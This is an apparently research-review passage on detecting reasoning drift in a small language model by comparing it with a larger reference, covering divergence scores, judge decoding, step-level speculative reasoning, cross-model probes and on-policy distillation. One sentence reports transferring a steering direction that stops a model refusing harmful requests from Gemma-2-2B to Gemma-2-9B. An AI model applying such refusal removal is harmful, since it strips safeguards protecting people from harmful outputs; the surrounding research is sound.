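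Even where the first choices matched, the KL divergence was above 0.4 in 10% of cases. Suppose the reference gives "12" a probability of 0.90 and "16" a probability of 0.01, while the smaller model gives them 0.40 and 0.35. Both models rank "12" first, but the divergence is about 0.60. The smaller model would get the discount right if it always wrote its first choice, but if it sampled tokens by probability, it would write "16" about a third of the time.

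A large divergence between the two models doesn't show which one is right. Wang and colleagues, who used divergence to select training examples, acknowledge that it can also be large when both models are reasoning incorrectly. To reduce the risk of selecting such examples, they used only the first 128 tokens of solutions to school mathematics problems.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, looked at text that the small model wrote, which is closer to a checker's situation. The small model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a base model, which has not had the later training that produces a reasoning model. The reference was Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. They scored each position by the expected surprisal under the reference, $H(P_s) + D(P_s \,\|\, P_r)$.

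A few tokens accounted for most of the total. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every token contributes equally and close to 1 if a single token contributes everything. It averaged 0.936 over six sets of mathematics problems. The highest-scoring 1% of tokens were most common about 5% of the way through an answer, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually goes wrong early.

Shen and colleagues also averaged the 100 highest scores in each answer and used the result to predict whether the answer was wrong. The AUROC was 0.851 on GSM8K and 0.773 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The small model's own entropy, averaged in the same way, reached 0.817 and 0.718. So the second model added only 0.03 to 0.06, similar to the small gain over own entropy that Gorbett and Jana found on GSM8K. Part of the signal may be length, since a longer answer has more tokens from which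 to draw the top 100. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Thinking*, found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones in all three reasoning models they compared.

### Is "wait" only a matter of style?

Many of the tokens on which models differ are words such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* when they compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had no special training in reasoning. The differences clustered at the start of sentences. When one of the two models is a reasoning model, their first choices might differ 40% of the time on the first token of a sentence, but only about 15% of the time a few tokens later.

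The rate of disagreement also depended on how the small model was trained. For small models without reasoning training, the rate fell to about 20% early in the answer and then rose to about 30%. For a small reasoning model of the same size, trained on data similar to the large model's, it stayed low throughout. A checker that counts disagreements would therefore find many more for a small model trained differently from the large one, even if both small models made equally few mistakes.

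Li and colleagues call these words stylistic, but Shen and colleagues count "wait" and "alternatively" as planning words, along with "so", "but" and "check". Planning words made up 1.9% of the tokens Shen and colleagues could classify, but 14% of those with the highest disagreement scores.

The smaller model isn't necessarily wrong at the token where the two models differ. Suppose it has written "15% of 80 is 16" and continues with "So", where the larger model would have written "Wait". The mistake is "16", not "So". "Wait" makes no claim, so it can't be false, but it can lead a model to recheck its work. By writing "So" instead, the smaller model missed a chance to correct its mistake. A checker that reported "So" as the error would be flagging the wrong token.

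### Correcting a few decision tokens

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the positions where the models disagreed most affect the final answer. The small model wrote the solution, and both models computed their distributions at every step. When the disagreement score passed a threshold and was well above its average over the previous 64 tokens, the 8B model wrote one token, and then the small model continued. The researchers set the threshold in advance on 500 school mathematics problems, so that either the top 3% or the top 5% of scores would pass it.

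The table gives average accuracy over the six sets of problems.

| Who writes the solution | Tokens written by the 8B model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model | none | 13.0% |
| 0.6B base model, with help at random positions | 25% | 26.4% |
| 0.6B base model, with help only at the start | 25% | 25.7% |
| 0.6B base model, with help where disagreement is high | about 4% | 29.1% |
| 0.6B base model, with help where disagreement is high | about 13% | 52.4% |
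| 0.6B base model, with help where its own entropy is high | about 8% | 65.8% |
| 0.6B thinking model | none | 43.4% |
| 8B thinking model | all | 78.1% |

Replacing 4% of the tokens at well-chosen positions helped more than replacing 25% at random. With 13% replaced, 152 of 400 problems went from no right answers in eight attempts to at least one, and only 3 went from at least one to none.

Shen and colleagues report that replacing 4% of the tokens closes 91% of the performance gap to the 0.6B thinking model, if a problem counts as solved when any of eight attempts is right. For ordinary accuracy, the recovery is 53%. Measured against the 8B model that supplies the tokens, it is only about 25%, and replacing 13% of the tokens raises it to about 61%.

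The experiment shows that a few positions have a large effect on the outcome, but not that the small model's tokens there were wrong. In one example, the base model misreads a question about a football match and keeps repeating the same wrong answer. With the 8B model's help, the solution contains phrases such as "Wait, let me check again" and reaches the right total. The 8B model may have improved the result partly by making the small model check its work, which base models have little training to do.

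Finding these positions also doesn't require a second model. When the small model's own entropy determined where the 8B model stepped in, accuracy was higher (65.8%) with fewer replacements than in the 52.4% result. That entropy is one of the two terms in the disagreement score, so some overlap between the positions the two methods select is expected.

### Good text that a larger model rejects

Disagreement with a larger model is not a reliable sign of error. *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) tested the strict rule from speculative decoding, which accepts a token only if it is the large model's own first choice. When Llama-3.1-405B checked answers written by GPT-4o, a strong model from OpenAI, it accepted only about two tokens on average before the first rejection. It also rejected many tokens in Wikipedia summaries written by people. The rule measures how closely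 a text resembles what the large model would have written, so even good text can fail it within a few words.

Bachmann and colleagues replaced this test with one for correctness. They had noticed that a large model often responds to a mistake in the preceding text. When they made Llama-405B begin an answer by saying that the capital of France is Berlin, it then corrected the error. They therefore trained a linear classifier to classify each drafted token as correct or incorrect from the large model's hidden state for that token.

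The training data was 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Several models wrote the answers, and the researchers marked the mistakes by hand because language models had marked them too imprecisely. The classifier learned to accept every token of a right answer and the tokens of a wrong answer up to the mistake, and to reject the mistaken tokens. In use, a token passes if the classifier gives it more than a 50% chance of being correct or if the ordinary rule accepts it.

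With Llama-8B as the drafter and Llama-405B as the checker, the average run of accepted tokens rose from 6.3 to 19.7. With Llama-70B as the checker, it rose from 6.4 to 18.8. Accuracy stayed close to the large model's. When the program instead used a looser agreement rule, accepting any token among the large model's five most probable, accuracy was hardly better than the small model's own.

The classifier depends on having seen similar mistakes. After Bachmann and colleagues removed all programming examples from its training data, accuracy on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, was 80.4%, compared with 86.6% for the large model and 71.3% for the small one. Unlike plain comparison, a check that accepts unfamiliar wording therefore needs examples in which people have marked the errors.

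A looser agreement rule can still help when the drafted text comes from a good source. In *Alignment-Augmented Speculative Decoding with Alignment Sampling and Conditional Verification* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the drafts are phrases copied from the prompt. The model accepts a copied token if its probability passes a threshold, even if another token is more probable. Across eight sets of tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score to 47.98, from 44.69 when it always wrote its most probable token. So a model's most probable token isn't always the one that leads to the best score.

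### Checking whole reasoning steps

Comparing whole steps is another way to handle differences in wording. "The discount is 12" and "you save 12" share few tokens, but a model can compare the two sentences and classify them as equivalent. Step-level speculative reasoning uses this idea to save time. A small model writes most of the steps, and a test determines when the large model takes over.

In SpecReason, a method from 2025, the small model proposes a step and the large model gives it a score. If the score is below a threshold, the large model writes the step itself. Liu and He (2026), in *ConfSpec*, tested SpecReason against their own method, which works differently:

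1. The small model drafts five steps.
2. The large model writes its own version of each step, using the earlier drafted steps as part of its prefix. It writes the five versions in parallel, which saves time.
3. The small model compares each pair and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the two versions are equivalent.
4. If the small model gives its answer a probability of at least 0.9, that answer stands. Otherwise the large model decides.
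5. The program keeps the drafted steps up to the first rejection. The large model takes over if no draft passes.

The table gives their results for DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and one set of programming problems (HumanEval). Speed is relative to the large model alone.

| Method | Who judges the small model's step | Threshold | Accuracy | Speed |
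|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | – | – | 82.0% | 1.00× |
| SpecReason | large model, by score | 7 | 64.8% | 1.72× |
| SpecReason | large model, by score | 9 | 76.5% | 0.96× |
| ConfSpec | small model, or large model if unsure | 0.9 | 81.5% | 1.68× |
| ConfSpec | small model, or large model if unsure | 0.8 | 72.6% | 1.83× |
| ConfSpec variant | always the small model | – | 60.9% | 2.17× |
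| ConfSpec variant | always the large model | – | 81.8% | 1.42× |

The SpecReason figures come from Liu and He, who developed a competing method, ConfSpec, and chose the settings. They think SpecReason loses accuracy because the large model gives high scores to steps that are fluent but wrong. The pattern was similar with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The large model alone scored 86.3%. ConfSpec scored 86.2% and ran 1.30 times as fast, while SpecReason scored 68.0% and 80.5% at the two thresholds.

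Lowering ConfSpec's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 68.8% to 49.4%. Liu and He justify relying on the small model's confident judgments by reporting that they are usually accurate, taking the large model's judgments as ground truth. For the 1.5B model, accuracy was 56% over all judgments and 81% over those with a probability of at least 0.9. These figures measure how often the two models agreed, not how often either was right about the steps.

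Speculative Thinking switches to the large model based on keywords in the small model's text. It doesn't compare the two models' steps or use a probability threshold. After a paragraph break, the small model writes one more sentence, and if that sentence contains a word such as "wait", "alternatively" or "yeah", the large model takes over for a short stretch. The large model also takes over when the small model starts to verify its work or has expressed doubt too many times.

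Yang and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 89.4% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 41.9% on GPQA, with the large model writing 17% to 19% of the tokens. Both scores remained below the large model's own 92.8% and 61.6%. They estimate from the amount of computation that the combination runs about three times as fast as the large model alone, but they did not time it.

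### Valid steps that fail the check

Comparing whole steps solves the problem of wording, but a valid alternative method can still fail the comparison. Suppose the smaller model writes "the sale price is 85% of 80, which is 68" and the reference writes "the discount is 15% of 80, which is 12". Both steps are correct and lead to the same total of 73, but they don't mean the same thing, so an equivalence check may well reject the smaller model's step.

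Rejecting a valid step does little harm in a system built for speed, because the large model writes another step. The final accuracy stays high and doesn't show how many valid steps the check rejected. Each of those rejections would be a false alarm in a system built to find errors. ConfSpec's accuracy of 81.5% therefore doesn't measure how well its equivalence check would detect reasoning drift.

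The other methods have different weaknesses. Scoring each step, as SpecReason does, could allow an unfamiliar approach through because the step isn't compared with one of the large model's own, but it may also let through a well-written mistake. Speculative Thinking would miss the original error in the jacket problem if the smaller model wrote "15% of 80 is 16" and continued without any sign of doubt.

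Liu and He suggest a definition of equivalence that would handle the 85% route better. Two steps are equivalent if they lead to similar probabilities for what follows, including the final answer. Their program only approximates this, by prompting a model to compare the two steps. Fu and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which the large model continues from each version to a final answer and a verifier compares the quality of the results. The 85% route would pass because both continuations should reach 73. However, this test takes far more computation than checking one sentence, and a false step would also pass if the large model corrected the mistake before the end.

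## Can the models' internal states be compared?

The scores described so far use only the models' outputs. A model computes those outputs from its hidden states, so comparing the hidden states might reveal errors that don't show up in the probabilities. However, a program can't subtract one model's state from the other's, because the states have different lengths. For each token, a layer of Gemma-2-2B produces 2,304 numbers and a layer of Gemma-2-9B produces 3,584. Subtraction would be meaningless even if the lengths matched, because each model develops its own arrangement of these numbers during training, so the hundredth number in one model has no particular connection to the hundredth in the other.

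One way around this is to fit a map that translates one model's states into the other's. Another is to have a second model read the smaller model's text and to look for signs of error only in the second model's states.

### Fitting a map between the models

To fit a map, researchers run the same texts through models A and B and record both hidden states for each text $x$. They then look for a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$ such that

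$$h_B(x) \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A(x) + b_{A\to B}.$$

A function of this form is called affine. The matrix can rotate, stretch and change the number of dimensions, and the vector shifts the result. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, choose the map that minimises

$$\sum_x \|h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\|^2 + \alpha\|M\|_F^2.$$

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$, a penalty that keeps the map from fitting noise. Fitting the map requires only texts that both models have processed, without labels.

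If A is the smaller model and B is the reference, an obvious candidate for a drift score is the part of the reference's state that the map fails to predict:

$$r(x) = \|h_B(x) - M_{A\to B}\,h_A(x) - b_{A\to B}\|$$

This leftover is large even on ordinary text. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 Wikipedia texts. On new Wikipedia sentences, the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's states. On restaurant and shop reviews and on answers to trick questions, they explained 13% to 47%.

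### Carrying probes and steering directions across

A map can also transfer a single direction in the hidden space, but probes and steering directions need different rules. A probe is a direction $w$ that turns a hidden state $h$ into a score, $w^\top h$, which might be high for true statements and low for false ones. Researchers add a steering direction $\delta$ to the hidden state to change what the model writes.

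A steering direction goes through the forward map. If A's state moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the mapped state moves by

$$\big(M_{A\to B}(h_A + \delta) + b_{A\to B}\big) - \big(M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}\big) = M_{A\to B}\,\delta,$$

and the offset $b$ cancels.

A probe trained on A needs one of A's states as its input, but in model B only B's state is available. The reverse map, which researchers fit separately, first translates that state back:

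$$w^\top\big(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}\big) = \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w\big)^\top h_B + \text{constant}$$

So the right probe for B is $M_{B\to A}^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to $w$. The constant shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and B stores the same information as A but with the first number ten times as large. The steering direction (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B. A probe that adds A's two numbers must divide B's first number by ten before adding to get the same result, so its weights change from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1).

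The choice of rule affects how well transferred probes work. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and positive sentiment between their three models, in twelve combinations of concept and model pair. With the correct rule, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of the amount above 0.5 has an AUROC of about 0.89. When they used the steering rule for probes going into Gemma, the share fell to between −10% and 17%.

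Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, this was a smaller share than the probes kept. The comparison is rough because AUROC changes little near the top of its scale. On a measure of the distance between the two groups' scores, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 combinations. Sadeghi and Becker's categories, which they had set in advance, put nine combinations down as inconclusive.

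### Maps between small and large models

Those three models are similar in size. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. Stitching means running the first layers of one model, mapping the result into the other model's space and using the other model's remaining layers to predict the next token. The table gives the average surprisal of the correct next token on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

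| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every stitched combination predicted worse than the smaller model alone, though the difference was only 0.01 when GPT-2 small was stitched into GPT-2 medium. When the 2B Gemma model supplied the first layers, surprisal was 39% higher than for the 9B model alone. An affine map therefore loses information that the later layers need, even when the text contains no errors.

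The map does preserve simple properties. A probe trained on the 70M Pythia model and applied through the map, without retraining, was about as accurate as the 160M model's own probe when averaged over eight classification datasets.

Steering directions transferred unevenly between models. Chen and colleagues took directions that make a Gemma model answer in a particular language and moved them between the 2B and 9B models. The transferred direction worked about as well as the model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others. It tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

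Chen and colleagues also sorted GPT-2's internal features into structural ones, such as a feature that responds to the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as a feature that responds to food. Structural features transferred more consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. If so, a map from the smaller model would leave out much of the specialised knowledge that makes the larger model useful as a checker.

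Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, had more success with steering. They propose that an affine map relates the hidden states of models with the same tokenizer and training data, and they fitted one from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens. They used it to map a direction that stops the 2B model from refusing harmful requests into the 9B model, where it had the same effect as a direction found there directly, although each measurement averaged only 15 samples.

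Bello and colleagues also steered the 9B model on multiple-choice questions, once with its own directions and once with directions from the 2B model. On most tasks, the model's preferences between the two choices were highly correlated across the two kinds of steering. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because without steering the two sets of preferences would be identical, giving a correlation of 1. Bello and colleagues also add the map's offset to the transferred direction, although by the derivation above it should cancel.

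A map can even come from the vectors a model uses to turn its final hidden state into token scores. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted one on 100,000 tokens and used it to steer Llama-3-8B with directions from the 1B and 3B versions.

Results on probes matter more than results on steering for checking answers. Sadeghi and Becker found that even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept isn't the one that best changes the model's behaviour. In Gemma, the difference between the average states for true and false answers had an AUROC of only 0.60 as a probe, yet steering with it made the model favour true answers. So a direction that steers well in a larger model may be of little use for detecting errors there. None of these studies tested whether the leftover $r$ grows where a model's reasoning goes wrong.

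### Probing a model that reads the text

In the second approach, which needs no map, the smaller model writes an answer, the reference processes it in one forward pass, and a probe trained on the reference's hidden states scores each token. The classifier in *Judge Decoding* works this way, and both need training texts with marked errors.

Most of the evidence concerns hallucinations, meaning statements that the facts or a supplied source don't support. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, produced the labels. It agreed with a human annotator on 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate test with planted errors, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

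The simplest probe computes, for each token $i$,

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A name or date receives the highest score of any of its tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B's own answers, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the model's own perplexity. A version that also trained small additions to the model's weights, known as LoRA adapters, reached 0.90.

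Obeso and colleagues then had each of five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, read the other models' answers. They used the adapter version, which partly retrains the reading model for the task. A probe's AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result, so the signal doesn't depend much on the internal state of the model that wrote the text. For Mistral-Small-24B, using training answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of its own also made little difference.

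Larger readers detected more errors whichever model had written the text, and every reader did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller reader doesn't know and so can't distinguish from inventions. Both effects favour using a large model to check a small one. However, the larger readers had more adapter weights, which may explain part of their advantage.

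### Can a smaller reader do as well?

*External Observers May See More Clearly* tested the reverse arrangement, in which a small model reads a larger one's text. Mistral-7B wrote answers based on supplied documents, and the task was to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. This is closer to locating reasoning drift than judging a whole answer is. The study trained the same five types of classifier on Mistral's own hidden states and on those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that read the same answers.

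Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination, and AUROC can look good when the target is this rare. The study so used the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged tokens are real onsets. Random guessing would score about 0.005.

| Classifier | Mistral-7B's own states | SmolLM2-1.7B's states |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
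| Recurrent network with label rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and label rules | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The label rules exclude impossible sequences, such as a hallucination that continues before it has begun. With these rules, the small outside reader did better than the 7B model's own states (a best score of 0.242 against 0.221). Without them, it did slightly worse. The comparison comes from one training run and one pair of models, and with only 57 onsets, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. A cautious reading is that the small reader did about as well as the 7B model's states.

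That still means that size alone can't explain why an outside reader helps. Gemma-2-2B's result also supports this. It is barely larger than SmolLM2 but scored 0.471 on SmolLM2's text, while the best reported score from SmolLM2's own states was 0.380. The study doesn't establish what makes a good reader. It also isn't clear that the layers need careful selection. In a check on SmolLM2's own errors, ten randomly picked layers gave onset F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, at least as high as those from the study's selected ten.

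### Do the probes work on new data?

A probe can learn to recognise something that merely accompanies errors in its training data, such as the type of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. The tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, but in only about half of the others.

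A leading detector, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 on the full collection. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else scored 0.71. Within the separate tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40. Much of its overall performance apparently came from distinguishing the tasks, which is easy to do from hidden states. A simple probe using one hidden state classified tasks as data-to-text or not with no errors on the test set.

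Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. A linear probe's score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and none of the five methods scored above 0.56. The Mistral test in *External Observers May See More Clearly* also uses RAGTruth, but only its question-answering part, so its classifiers couldn't use this particular shortcut. However, they were trained and tested on the same kind of data.

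Obeso and colleagues had better results on new data. Their probes, trained to detect invented names and dates, also distinguished right from wrong solutions to competition math problems, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 for Llama-3.3-70B without adapters. Each model's probe scored that model's own solutions. A solution's score was its highest token score, so differences in length may have helped separate right from wrong solutions, as they may have with Shen and colleagues' disagreement scores. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

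The difference between the two studies may be partly due to Obeso and colleagues' broader training data, which consisted of long answers on many subjects, including law, medicine and biography. But for either type of probe, a good score on familiar data is only weak evidence that it will work on a new kind of problem. A probe meant to find reasoning drift therefore needs testing on reasoning from problems unlike those in its training set.

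### Measuring similarity without a map

A program can compare how each model arranges the same set of texts instead of translating states between the models. If two texts about discounts are close together in one model, they may also be close together in the other. This works even when the two models' hidden states have different lengths.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes $n$ texts and builds an $n \times n$ table for each model. After subtracting the model's average state, the program fills entry $K_{ij}$ with the dot product of the states for texts $i$ and $j$. With $K$ for one model and $L$ for the other,

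$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

It equals 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale.

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the sizes of the distances. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ texts closest to text $i$ in model A, the score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

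In 2024, Huh and colleagues used such measures to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. If this were completely true, the internal states of two strong models would be closely comparable, and a departure from the shared pattern might indicate an error.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size inflates many of these scores. One cause is the width of the hidden states, meaning how many numbers each one contains. If two models' hidden states for $n$ texts were unrelated random numbers from a normal distribution, with $d$ numbers per state, their CKA would be about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 texts, that is 0.33 for states of 512 numbers and 0.80 for states of 4,096. Numbers in real hidden states are correlated, which usually makes the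 effect smaller, but wider models still look more alike than they are. Width does not affect the neighbour overlap expected by chance, which is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, or about 1% for ten.

The other cause is the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

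Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for the real pairing of inputs, including the search for the highest layer pair if there is one.
2. Shuffle the inputs in one model, so that each state is paired with the state for a random other input. Use the same shuffle for all layers.
3. Recompute the score in the same way, and repeat with many shuffles.
4. Set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
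5. Rescale the real score $s$ to $\max\left(0, \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$.

If the raw CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the corrected score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

The correction was applied to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models seem to agree more about which inputs belong together, but most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from model size. These results are for language models paired with vision models, so they may not carry over exactly to a small and a large language model.

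*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. CKA and neighbour overlap differ in scale, but also in whether the sizes of the distances count. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores those sizes. The measure takes the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links that the two models' networks share. This overlap also remained after the shuffling correction and rose with ability, almost in step with neighbour overlap.

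They then required the distances to match as well. They scaled the distances in each model to a common range and gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two scaled distances and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39, and between 35% and 39% of the original agreement remained. At $\tau = 0.01$, where a 1% difference has nearly the same effect, less than 6% remained. Some fall is inevitable, since a stricter test can only lower the score. The more telling result is that the rise with ability also weakened as the test became stricter. Models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, and much less on how far apart they are.

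### Why a raw distance is not a drift score

CKA and neighbour overlap compare how two models arrange a whole collection of texts, so they can't show whether a single step is wrong. For one step in one solution, the natural measure is the leftover $r$ from a fitted map. But $r$ is a distance, and it can be large even when the step is correct, because the map is imperfect, the text is of an unfamiliar kind, or the reference represents details that the smaller model doesn't.

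Suppose that $r$ is 40 just after the smaller model writes "15% of 80 is 16". On its own, this number means nothing. If $r$ averages 38 after correct numbers in similar solutions, with a standard deviation of 5, then 40 is ordinary. If the average is 20, with the same standard deviation, then 40 is four standard deviations too high and worth investigating. A usable score would be

$$z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

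where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $r$ for correct steps in the same kind of text.

The shuffling correction shows what the score would be if the two models' states were unrelated. It doesn't provide the baseline a drift score needs, which is the normal score when the models are related and the reasoning is sound. Even a low $z$ wouldn't prove a step correct, since both models may make the same mistake.

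To estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$, researchers need solutions whose steps they know to be correct, so the comparison no longer works without an answer key. If they also have solutions with marked errors, they can train a probe directly on the reference's hidden states, without the map.

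## Does the larger model stay reliable after the smaller one has made a mistake?

A larger model continuing from a smaller model's mistake is right much less often than when it solves the same problem alone, and it frequently gives the smaller model's wrong answer. Most of the evidence comes from on-policy distillation, a training method in which a larger model scores every token that a smaller model writes. A checker makes nearly the same calculation, so measurements of these scores in training are also relevant to detecting reasoning drift.

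### How on-policy distillation works

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. It gets little practice with its own mistakes, although in use it has to continue from them. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead:

1. The student answers a problem.
2. The teacher reads the answer in one forward pass and produces a distribution for the next token at every position.
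3. For each token $y_t$ in the answer, a program computes $A_t = \log P_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $P_r$ is the teacher's distribution and $P_s$ the student's.
4. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens with a positive $A_t$ and less likely to write tokens with a negative one.
5. The student answers more problems, and the process repeats.

In the jacket problem, the student gave "16" a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gave it 0.01. $A_t$ is therefore log(0.01/0.95) = −4.55, and training makes "16" less likely. If the student had written "12", $A_t$ would have been log(0.90/0.04) = 3.11.

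On average over the tokens the student might write, $-A_t$ equals the KL divergence $D(P_s \,\|\, P_r)$. The method therefore tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_s}\left[\sum_t D\big(P_s(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_r(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Researchers call this order, with the student first, reverse KL, and the opposite order forward KL.

A smaller divergence from the teacher doesn't always mean better reasoning. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports training in which both the divergence and accuracy on new problems fell. It attributes this to the teacher's scores after a mistake, which can't correct the mistake and may reinforce what follows. The divergence can also stop falling early. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained students with five larger teachers, and after 200 updates the divergence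 was on average only 25.1% lower than at the start.

### What the scores look like after a mistake

Prefix failure occurs when a stronger model becomes less reliable because it has to continue or score another model's flawed or unfamiliar text. In the jacket problem, the reference model would probably not have written "15% of 80 is 16". Once that sentence is in the prefix, likely continuations either build on the false number or take it back, often with a "Wait" or "Actually".

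Suppose the smaller model continues with "So 80 − 16 = 64, and 64 + 5 = 69". The table shows the surprisal of four tokens under two possible references, again with invented probabilities. The first reference gives "So" a probability of 0.9, while the second gives "So" 0.5 and "Wait" 0.4.

| Token the smaller model writes | Reference that builds on the mistake | Reference that tries to correct it |
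|---|---|---|
| "16", after "15% of 80 is" | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| "So", at the start of the next sentence | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| "64", after "80 − 16 =" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "69", after "64 + 5 =" | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the first reference, only "16" looks suspect, because the later numbers follow from it. A checker that uses the highest surprisal would still locate the error correctly. But if the reference assigns "16" low surprisal when it first appears, the checker has almost no chance of catching the error in later steps.

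The second reference strongly suggests that something is wrong, but surprisal barely reflects this, because "So" still has a probability of one half and almost any model will predict "64" after "80 − 16 =".

Comparing whole distributions can reveal the hint, but the size of the difference depends on the order of comparison. Suppose the smaller model gives "So" 0.98, "Wait" 0.01 and everything else 0.01, while the reference gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then $D(P_s \,\|\, P_r)$ is 0.60 and $D(P_r \,\|\, P_s)$ is 1.37. So $D(P_s \,\|\, P_r)$, which was better for finding "16", is worse for detecting that the reference gives a correction much more probability than the smaller model does.

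*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in training. Reverse KL gives most weight to the tokens the student already favours, which continue the mistake, while forward KL gives more weight to the teacher's correction.

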